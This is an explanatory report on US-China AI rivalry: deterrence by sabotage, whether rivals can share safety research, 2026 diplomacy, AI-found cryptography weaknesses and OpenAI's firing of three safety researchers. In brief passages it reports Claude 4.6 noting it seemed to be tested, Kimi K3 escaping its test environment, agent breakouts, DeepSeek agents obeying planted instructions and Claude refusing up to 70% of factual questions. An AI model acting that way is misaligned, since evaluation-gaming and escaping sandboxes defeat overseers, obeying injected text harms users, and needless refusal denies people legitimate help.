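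Hendrycks and colleagues write that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which states deter rivals' bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, but that governments need to maintain it. They say each side should state clearly what would provoke it and how it would respond, build its data centres far from cities, and open them to some inspection so that rivals don't attack sites that only run chatbots. They do not want the standoff to last for decades, and hope that fear of sabotage would push governments to agree on ways to check one another's projects.

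The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that MAIM would work. In its basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Sabotage therefore happens, whereas under MAIM the threat of it is supposed to make it unnecessary. The contest becomes even less stable when Root adds weapons of sudden, overwhelming power and the possibility of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as AI that nobody controls.

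Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that MAIM deters only governments that already believe in it, would probably be temporary, and could escalate into war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a standoff as a possible default and suggests that states could make it more stable by getting better at spying on and sabotaging one another. But the spying that reassures a state also helps it steal its rival's model.

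Secrecy also undermines sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But a victim that mistakes an attack for a bug will fix the bug and carry on. Secret sabotage can delay a project, but it can't deter the victim unless the victim knows that somebody attacked it and why.

American technology firms have also kept building large data centres above ground, as if no one were deterring them, while mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) was supposedly in force. Supporters of MAIM can answer that these are ordinary commercial sites and that nobody has yet done anything that would trigger an attack. But nobody has publicly said what would trigger one, and there may be no clear point at which AI starts improving itself without people.

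Iran was already at war when it targeted data centres, whereas a government at peace that fired on an American or Chinese one would be starting a war.

### Is losing to a hostile state worse?

People who acknowledge all the dangers of a race can still think that losing it would be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that it could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. Armstrong and colleagues would describe it as an enmity above 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but they left such cases out of their paper.

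Katzke and Futerman show how careful reasoning could lead a government to build an AI it might lose control of. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad as losing control, whether or not China controls the result. The United States will go ahead because 10% is less than 20%, even though losing control would endanger everyone alive. If the Chinese government believes the same about the United States, it will go ahead too.

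The calculation changes if the government can influence the chance that China has a secret project. If an agreement with inspections cut that chance to 5%, the government would do better to hold back, provided the inspectors were credible. Announcing a race probably raises the chance instead. Hostile talk about the race may do the same, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018.

The result also depends on treating a Chinese victory as equal to human extinction. A country that lost the race would still have its people and might regain its freedom, as many defeated countries have. The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice during the Manhattan Project, when some of his colleagues feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, and he set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.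 A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large. Governments would also be imposing that risk on countries outside the race, whose people would have no say in it.

Supporters of racing can fairly answer that some defeats are permanent. A dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall, because it could watch everyone and would not need soldiers who might refuse orders. American supporters fear such a regime in Beijing, while China's government fears that the United States could impose its will on China forever. Other countries might not trust either to treat them well. The case for beating a particular rival therefore depends on what the winner would do with its power, which voters or party members have little chance to find out during a secret race.

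All of these positions assume that AI will give its first owner sudden and overwhelming power. The Cipher Brief's essayist disagrees, describing AI as a technology that advances continuously, with no point at which one side wins for good. If that is right, finishing second is an ordinary disadvantage, like having a weaker car industry, and hardly worth a 10% risk of catastrophe to avoid. States could still compete hard over factories and armies without risking the development of systems they could not control.

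If the power does come suddenly, racing is a good bet only under an unusual combination of conditions. The first team to build such a system must be able to control it on the first attempt and in a hurry. Its rivals must fail to notice in time or be unable to stop it. And the winner must use its power better than the loser would have. A government can do little to bring about the first condition while it is racing, and its efforts to stay ahead make its rivals watch it more closely.

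## Can rivals share safety research without giving away an advantage?

States that keep racing could still lower the danger by sharing what they learn about making AI safe. A model that escapes in China or the United States can damage the other country's networks, so each country gains when the other's laboratories use good safety methods. But developers usually can't use a method until someone explains it to them, and the explanation may help a rival build a stronger model or reveal something secret. When safety work also improves a model's general abilities, researchers call that side effect a capability externality.

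### How a safety method made better products

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only been pre-trained predicts how a text will continue. If asked a question, it may reply with more questions, invent facts or produce abuse, because the internet text it learned from contains all of those. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tried to fix this in its GPT-3 model.

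OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered more requests, the second model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to earn higher scores. The first step needed only about 13,000 requests and the second about 33,000.

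InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways. When it had to answer from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

InstructGPT was also much more useful. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Between models of the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Any rival that read the paper could learn how to make a small model that people prefer to one over 100 times as large.

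Human feedback mainly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had no more knowledge than GPT-3, and the training lowered its scores on some standard language tests, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. The team had to adjust the method to recover most of the loss. Such training helps most when a laboratory has a good raw model but a poor product, and a follower can be in that position as well as a leader. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and laboratories in America and China have since made versions of it a normal part of post-training.

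Safety researchers still argue about whether this work did more harm than good. Critics credit it with much of ChatGPT's success, and so with the rush of investment that followed. Defenders reply that training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well, that other companies would soon have adopted the method anyway, and that researchers needed it before they could study harder problems. If the defenders are right about the timing, OpenAI gave its rivals one technique months or a year sooner than they would otherwise have had it.

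Safety research may increasingly make AI systems more useful as well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers cannot make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system for automated research, so trouble with alignment may hold back capability. A laboratory that learned to trust the AI systems doing its research could let them work faster. Other safety findings, such as the discovery that a popular safety test is unreliable, do not make any model more capable.

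### Four risks in four kinds of research

Since the side effects vary so much, it makes sense to judge each kind of research separately. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) do this for cooperation between states such as the United States and China in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which considers four risks. Joint work could advance the most capable AI, which a state may not want if it hoped to keep the gains to itself. It could help the rival more than it helps the state's own laboratories. It could expose secrets, as when a study of how AI might attack a power grid requires details of the grid. It could also let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

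The table gives their ratings for four areas of research.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

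Verification means checking a claim that a developer has already made, such as that it trained a model on a particular dataset. The verifier learns only whether the claim is true, not what other data went into the model. Rivals can therefore agree in advance on what a check may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty.

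Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a company's safety framework should cover. Sharing them gives away little, because experts on both sides mostly know this material already. However, governments sometimes push international standards that favour their own companies.

Infrastructure and evaluations are riskier to share because a rival can use them for other purposes. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a weapons model, though general testing software carries much less risk. Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some products. Tests of hacking or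 weapons knowledge also rely on experts' secrets, unlike tests of whether a model spreads falsehoods.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and even the safer areas have weak points. Engineers may need to know a great deal about a chip to build a check into it. A partner could also design a verification tool with a hidden flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them. But openness carries a risk too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. They may learn where inspectors will look even if they gain no new capability and steal no secrets.

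### What the ratings leave out

Bucknall and colleagues explicitly do not investigate the benefits of cooperating in each area. This is a large omission, since research can be safe to share simply because it is unimportant.

Sharing safety protocols would give away almost nothing, since they mostly record what people already know, but it could still be very useful. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The paper adds that developers also need stronger incentives to use these methods, which a shared document cannot provide.

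Verification could bring larger benefits, because two hostile states are unlikely to keep an agreement on AI that neither can check. But it is not ready, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists technical problems that researchers would have to solve before countries could show one another that their AI systems have the properties they claim. Verification research, which has the best case for sharing, may therefore take the longest to become useful.

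*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the benefit of sharing safety knowledge. In its model, two countries pause the development of more capable AI for 36 months and check that both comply. If the agreement also requires the trailing country to do as much safety research as the leading one, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. The safer outcome gives both countries reason to keep cooperating until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

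The percentages depend on assumed inputs. In particular, the model assumes that safety research doesn't affect how fast AI improves, and RLHF shows that this assumption can fail. The model also leaves out the possibility, which Stafford and colleagues include in theirs, that making AI safer could tempt a state to use systems it would otherwise have left alone. The estimate is therefore best read as the value of sharing safety research that doesn't also improve capabilities.

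### Testing a method from 2026

Shared training-data filters are a good test of the framework. The Singapore Consensus recommends them to keep weapons-related material out of the text developers use to pre-train their models. A program scores each document and discards the dangerous ones. A model that was never trained on instructions for making a nerve agent is harder to trick into giving them. According to the Singapore Consensus, filtering is also currently the hardest safeguard to remove once a developer has published a model's weights.

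The United States has an unusually strong interest in Chinese laboratories using such filters, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. China has the same interest in filters on American open models.

The filters would hardly advance the frontier, and they would give a rival little relative advantage. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model trained on filtered text produced less harmful writing but became slightly worse at predicting language. Software that quickly sorts huge collections of text could help a laboratory pick better training data for any purpose, but the leading laboratories already have it.

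The main difficulty in sharing a filter that recognises the most dangerous documents is protecting secrets. Anyone could use the filter to find those documents by running it over the internet and keeping whatever it rejects. If government weapons scientists helped design it, the pattern of rejections would also hint at which published facts they consider important. The Singapore Consensus also recommends that developers filter out child sexual abuse material, which carries much less of this risk because those filters do not draw on state secrets.

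A partner could also sabotage the filter by adding rules that discard harmless chemistry, which would make the other country's models worse at industrial research, or by leaving a gap that lets a particular recipe through. Publishing the filter would help outsiders catch this, but it would also let anyone use it to search for dangerous recipes.

Rivals could avoid most of this by publishing the general method rather than the whole filter, along with test results showing how much dangerous knowledge it removes and how much ordinary ability the model loses. Each country could then build its own filter with its own scientists. Each filter would miss some things that the other country's experts know about, because those experts would keep their knowledge secret.

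Even a perfect filter on a model's training data would do little against a hostile state whose own weapons scientists could train the model on the missing material. Such filters mostly protect against people who can download a model but cannot add that knowledge themselves.

### What the nuclear age and the code-makers teach

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops people without authority from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The United States had reason to share them because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and the locks would not make Soviet warheads more powerful. Early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

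More complex safety technology is harder to share. Hatz describes a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including cases that failed. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Some AI safety ideas, like early locks on nuclear weapons, are simple enough to describe in a short paper. Others work only if someone tests and adjusts them on the model in question, and no laboratory will readily give a rival that kind of access to its best model.

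The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 shows that enemies can do more than exchange papers. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. A similar effort on AI would be much harder, because the American and Soviet governments had already agreed on a limit and only had to agree on how to check it.

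Secrecy has a mixed record too. From 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues not to publish work on nuclear fission that might help Germany build a bomb. A French team published anyway, but in 1940 American physicists set up a voluntary system in which journals sent fission papers to a committee that could hold them back. This may have helped, because the Americans withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, while German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much difference that made.

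The halt in publication also gave the Soviets a clue. In 1942 the young physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in a library that the leading Western researchers on fission had stopped publishing, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies were sending similar warnings. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace, who concluded that Szilárd's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. An AI laboratory that abruptly stopped publishing on one subject would give its rivals the same kind of clue. It would reveal less if it had never published on the subject, or if it stopped publishing on many subjects at once.

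In the 1970s American intelligence tried to keep university mathematicians' research on codes secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The following year an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing such research abroad might break arms-export rules. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application for an encryption device, then withdrew it after protests. By the early 1980s the two sides had agreed that researchers could voluntarily show the NSA their papers before publishing them.

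Publishing cryptography research made the NSA's job harder, because foreign governments and criminals also got codes that were hard to break. But codes based on that research now protect online banking and private messages, including those of Americans, and decades of public attempts to break such codes have exposed weak designs.

The same decade shows why a rival may refuse a safety tool that comes without an explanation. The NSA advised IBM on a national encryption standard, and the reasons for parts of the design stayed secret. Critics suspected a back door. In 1990 two Israeli researchers published a powerful method of attack, which the standard resisted unusually well. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known about the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request. The secret design choices that critics distrusted had made the standard stronger, but the NSA had also encouraged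 a shorter key, which made it easier to break by trying every possible key. A Chinese laboratory would have similar reason to be suspicious of an unexplained American safety tool, as would an American laboratory offered a Chinese one.

### Publish by default, publish selectively, or classify

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that companies probably do less basic safety research than society needs, because the funder pays the whole cost up front while much of the benefit goes to others. Once the research exists, keeping it private wastes much of its value, which is an economic argument for publishing by default. But publication does not solve the funding problem and may worsen it, because competitors can use the results without paying. Governments would still need to provide grants.

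Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes, as it did in cryptography. It works least well for findings that a hostile reader can use immediately, such as a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards. A policy of openness would have led to the immediate release of RLHF.

Selective publication aims to keep the benefits of sharing while withholding research that would give rivals an advantage. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project that would publish its safety insights openly. Member states would collectively own its other commercially valuable inventions or could license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. But one discovery can be both a safety insight and a valuable invention. RLHF was both, and its full commercial value became clear only after publication.

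Rules for sharing are easier to write for reports about particular incidents and flaws than for general ideas. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends defining exactly what participants will share, giving different people different levels of access, and allowing them to use the information only to reduce risks. A company can enforce such rules on a report about a break-in, but not on a general idea that a researcher remembers after changing jobs.

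*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that rivals start small, with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and explore hardware checks and privacy-preserving audits later. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier than verification, which seems to imply the opposite order. The two views are compatible if early evaluations avoid subjects such as hacking and weapons, and if hardware checks come later mainly because nobody has perfected them.

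The case for classifying research is strongest when the work necessarily involves state secrets, as with tests of warhead design, or would give an attacker instructions. Supporters of wider secrecy add that safety and capability research are now so entangled that officials cannot reliably separate them paper by paper. That argument would justify keeping nearly all research secret, including the methods a country most wants its rivals to adopt.

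Secrecy also harms the people it is supposed to help. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who concluded from their study of the early nuclear age that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will make laboratories more secretive and public debate about the risks harder.

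Labeling safety findings as security information can also hide safety failures from outsiders. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was, because the model's output so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic published that finding in 2026. The finding gave Chinese and American competitors no new ability, but it did give them a reason to distrust reassuring results from their own tests. A developer that could label such findings as security information would be tempted to do so, because they are embarrassing as well as sensitive, and regulators, customers and foreign laboratories would not know what they were missing.

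Software companies partly solve this problem by often announcing that a flaw exists but withholding the details until users have had time to install a fix. An AI developer could likewise reveal that a safeguard fails, and how often, without publishing the method that defeats it. But a software fix may take days, while nobody yet knows how to fix some weaknesses of AI models, so the details could remain secret for years.

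## What do rival governments and companies share in practice?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and made some general promises, but by early December 2026 they had shown little sign of acting on them. Competing companies have shared more, mostly test results and warnings. When OpenAI and Anthropic discovered something that a hostile state could use, they announced that it existed and kept the details secret.

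### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a summit in California. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

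In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little change, since neither government was known to be planning anything else and the United States had already made the same commitment on its own. Because they did not define control, a president who launched missiles after a model wrongly reported an incoming attack would arguably have kept the promise. They also did not agree on any way to check that humans kept control.

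At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session planned for November, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

The channel could be used to deal with incidents like the breakouts of the previous summer. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that an attack was not deliberate if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure by accident. The channel could also help the two governments recognise the disguised third-party attacks that Chan fears.

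A message through the channel would be only a claim, since a government that had ordered an attack could also say that an agent had escaped. The other side would want evidence, such as the company's logs. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the channel. The channel also depends on someone answering, and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

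The United States and China each suspect the other of using safety proposals to slow its rival down. As Xi left Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Chinese state newspapers had reacted similarly that month when American executives called for restraint.

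Trump's remark does not rule out the channel, because a government can report an accident without explaining how its models work. His belief in an American lead may even help. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that it gives Trump more room to approve talks, although Chan considered an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use their next meeting to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. He also mentioned the incident channel but did not say whether it was working, according to VOA.

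On 19 November Trump and Xi met for an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, the same day that the new American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect. Earlier that day Trump had told the other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

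On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first promise would cover a small drone choosing its own target once its radio signal is jammed, but the second might not.

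Even the broader version would change little about how the United States says it fights. American officers approve the targets that Maven suggests, so humans are involved, however quickly they decide. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information an officer needs before approving a target.

The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. However, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This fits Bessent's account, but Xi's general appeal is not a commitment on military operations.

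| Step | What the governments said | What was known in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024 | The statement exists, but there is no agreed way to check it |
| Channel for AI incidents | Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set it up | No public confirmation that it is operating |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | A session was due in November | The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but reports of the summit describe no separate session for specialists |
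| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent said he expected it | No reported exchange |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed | No detailed text |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said the two countries would create some | No details |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant, George Chen, who expects farm trade to advance more easily than AI or chip controls and thinks easy results could build trust. The testing exchange will challenge Trump's position more than the incident channel will, because testing techniques can also improve products.

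### A warning in the Party's journal

Four days before Trump spoke of guardrails, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

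Chinese regulators had already described similar dangers in technical documents. The essay matters because officials across the Party read Qiushi, and a warning there makes the subject safer for them to raise. It is weaker evidence of a change in policy. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, that it does not call for slowing down, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "intelligence burst". A burst could be any period of rapid progress, whereas an explosion usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster.

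Xi had said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Daily Sabah. A state can do all of this while its companies continue at full speed, as Chinese companies are doing. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may see less reason for emergency limits than the essay's language suggests.

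### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results in August. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse such as planning attacks.

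The companies risked some embarrassment but gave away few secrets, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to explain how it had trained them. Each company knew its own models better than the other's, so the comparisons were not quite fair. In the same weeks, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

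Governments have tested models together. In late 2024 the American and British safety institutes, both since renamed, jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Both institutes belonged to a network formed that November, which also included Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU but not China.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around its test environment in August 2026. Such testing is easier for foreign institutes, which can download many Chinese models and examine them without asking, than for Chinese institutes, which need an American company's cooperation to test a closed model thoroughly.

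Governments can also use test results to promote their own country's companies. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow planted malicious instructions. That finding is useful to anyone who runs DeepSeek, including Chinese companies. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Chinese developers are less likely to welcome test results that are used to promote their competitors.

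### Talks outside government

Scholars and former officials can discuss subjects that their governments are not ready to negotiate, in meetings that diplomats call Track II. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held Track II meetings on AI and national security since October 2019, and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon head of policy, has taken part. In a separate series, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on "red lines" for AI, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

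In his essay for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, Chan proposes common limits on what models will do in hacking, chemistry and biology, so that a terrorist couldn't turn to whichever country's models had the weakest limits. He also wants the two countries to share information about people who try to misuse AI, including their requests, patterns of behaviour and possible identities. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, agrees but recommends starting with small steps, such as parallel safety rules and joint discussion of hypothetical crises.

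Sharing information about suspects would be the hardest to agree on. Chinese police already use AI against dissidents, so an American agency that handed over details of suspicious users might help them find a dissident. Chinese officials could have similar fears about sharing details of people whom Washington calls hackers. The two governments could begin by sharing requests and methods that contain no names. They could also limit the exchange to attacks both want to stop, such as a cult's attempt to make nerve gas.

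Neither Track II dialogue can commit a government to anything. Participants can work out wording and learn what the other side fears, but their governments decide whether to use any of it.

### The encryption discoveries

Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. The RSA method, for example, is secure only while nobody can quickly split a very large number into the two large primes that multiply to make it. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common method, relies on a different hard problem.

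During 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of this cryptography. They told the US government, and Google reported less progress, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The matter stayed secret for months.

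Officials then asked the laboratories to pause the work, partly because they feared China might steal it and use it to break encryption. It is unclear whether every company complied. OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to confirm on 5 December that they were still running tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Their joint statement, published by OpenAI, cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

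By then the warning was public. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national-security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) lists eight companies that called for a faster change the same day, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed but could not give all the details. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

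OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said they would strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the stronger safeguards cover both commercial and internal models. They may also hinder honest cryptographers, who test codes by trying to break them.

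Complete secrecy would not have worked for long, because the fix requires banks, hospitals and governments everywhere to replace their encryption, and few will hurry without a reason. But the announcement also helps rivals, because a Chinese or Russian laboratory now knows that AI can find weaknesses in the underlying mathematics and that the search is worth funding.

MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that Anthropic did publish another result on 30 November, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. It would also need a powerful quantum computer, which nobody has, so hostile states could not use it immediately and the standards' designers had time to respond. The two companies say that the withheld weaknesses are unrelated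 to this attack and do not affect the new standards.

Secrecy helps less the sooner a rival could find the same weaknesses, and Chinese laboratories may be able to do so within months. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, rather than several years from now, but many organisations will take longer. A pause in American research might not last long enough to protect those organisations, and it would leave defenders knowing less about which systems to replace first. The officials' worry about theft is still reasonable, because the two companies' protections are reportedly not designed to stop the best state hackers.

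New encryption can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded. Intelligence services can store encrypted traffic for years in the hope of reading it later, so a state that obtained a working way to decrypt it would gain old secrets as well as new ones.

Chinese officials who suspect that Washington uses safety to gain an advantage can easily cite this episode. American companies gave their findings to the US government, whose NSA breaks foreign codes, months before the public or most other countries heard about them. It is unclear from the public statements whether the companies also handed over their methods. But Chinese banks also learned from the warning that they should upgrade.

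VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime but thinks the handling of encryption was smart. So laboratories seem to share more with their own government than its voluntary testing rules suggest.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

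On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case involved METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' models and safeguards. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes both accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about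 safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send material the company has not cleared, or use an insecure channel. A company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. To judge the accounts, outsiders would need to know what information the researchers passed on, whether METR had permission to see it, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by other staff.

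OpenAI has good reason to control such information, since outside contacts can leak it. But an evaluator that receives only approved documents learns mainly what the company wants to show it. Much of what it needs comes from staff who can explain which safeguards they do not trust. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, other employees may now check with a lawyer before telling an evaluator about a problem, or not mention it.
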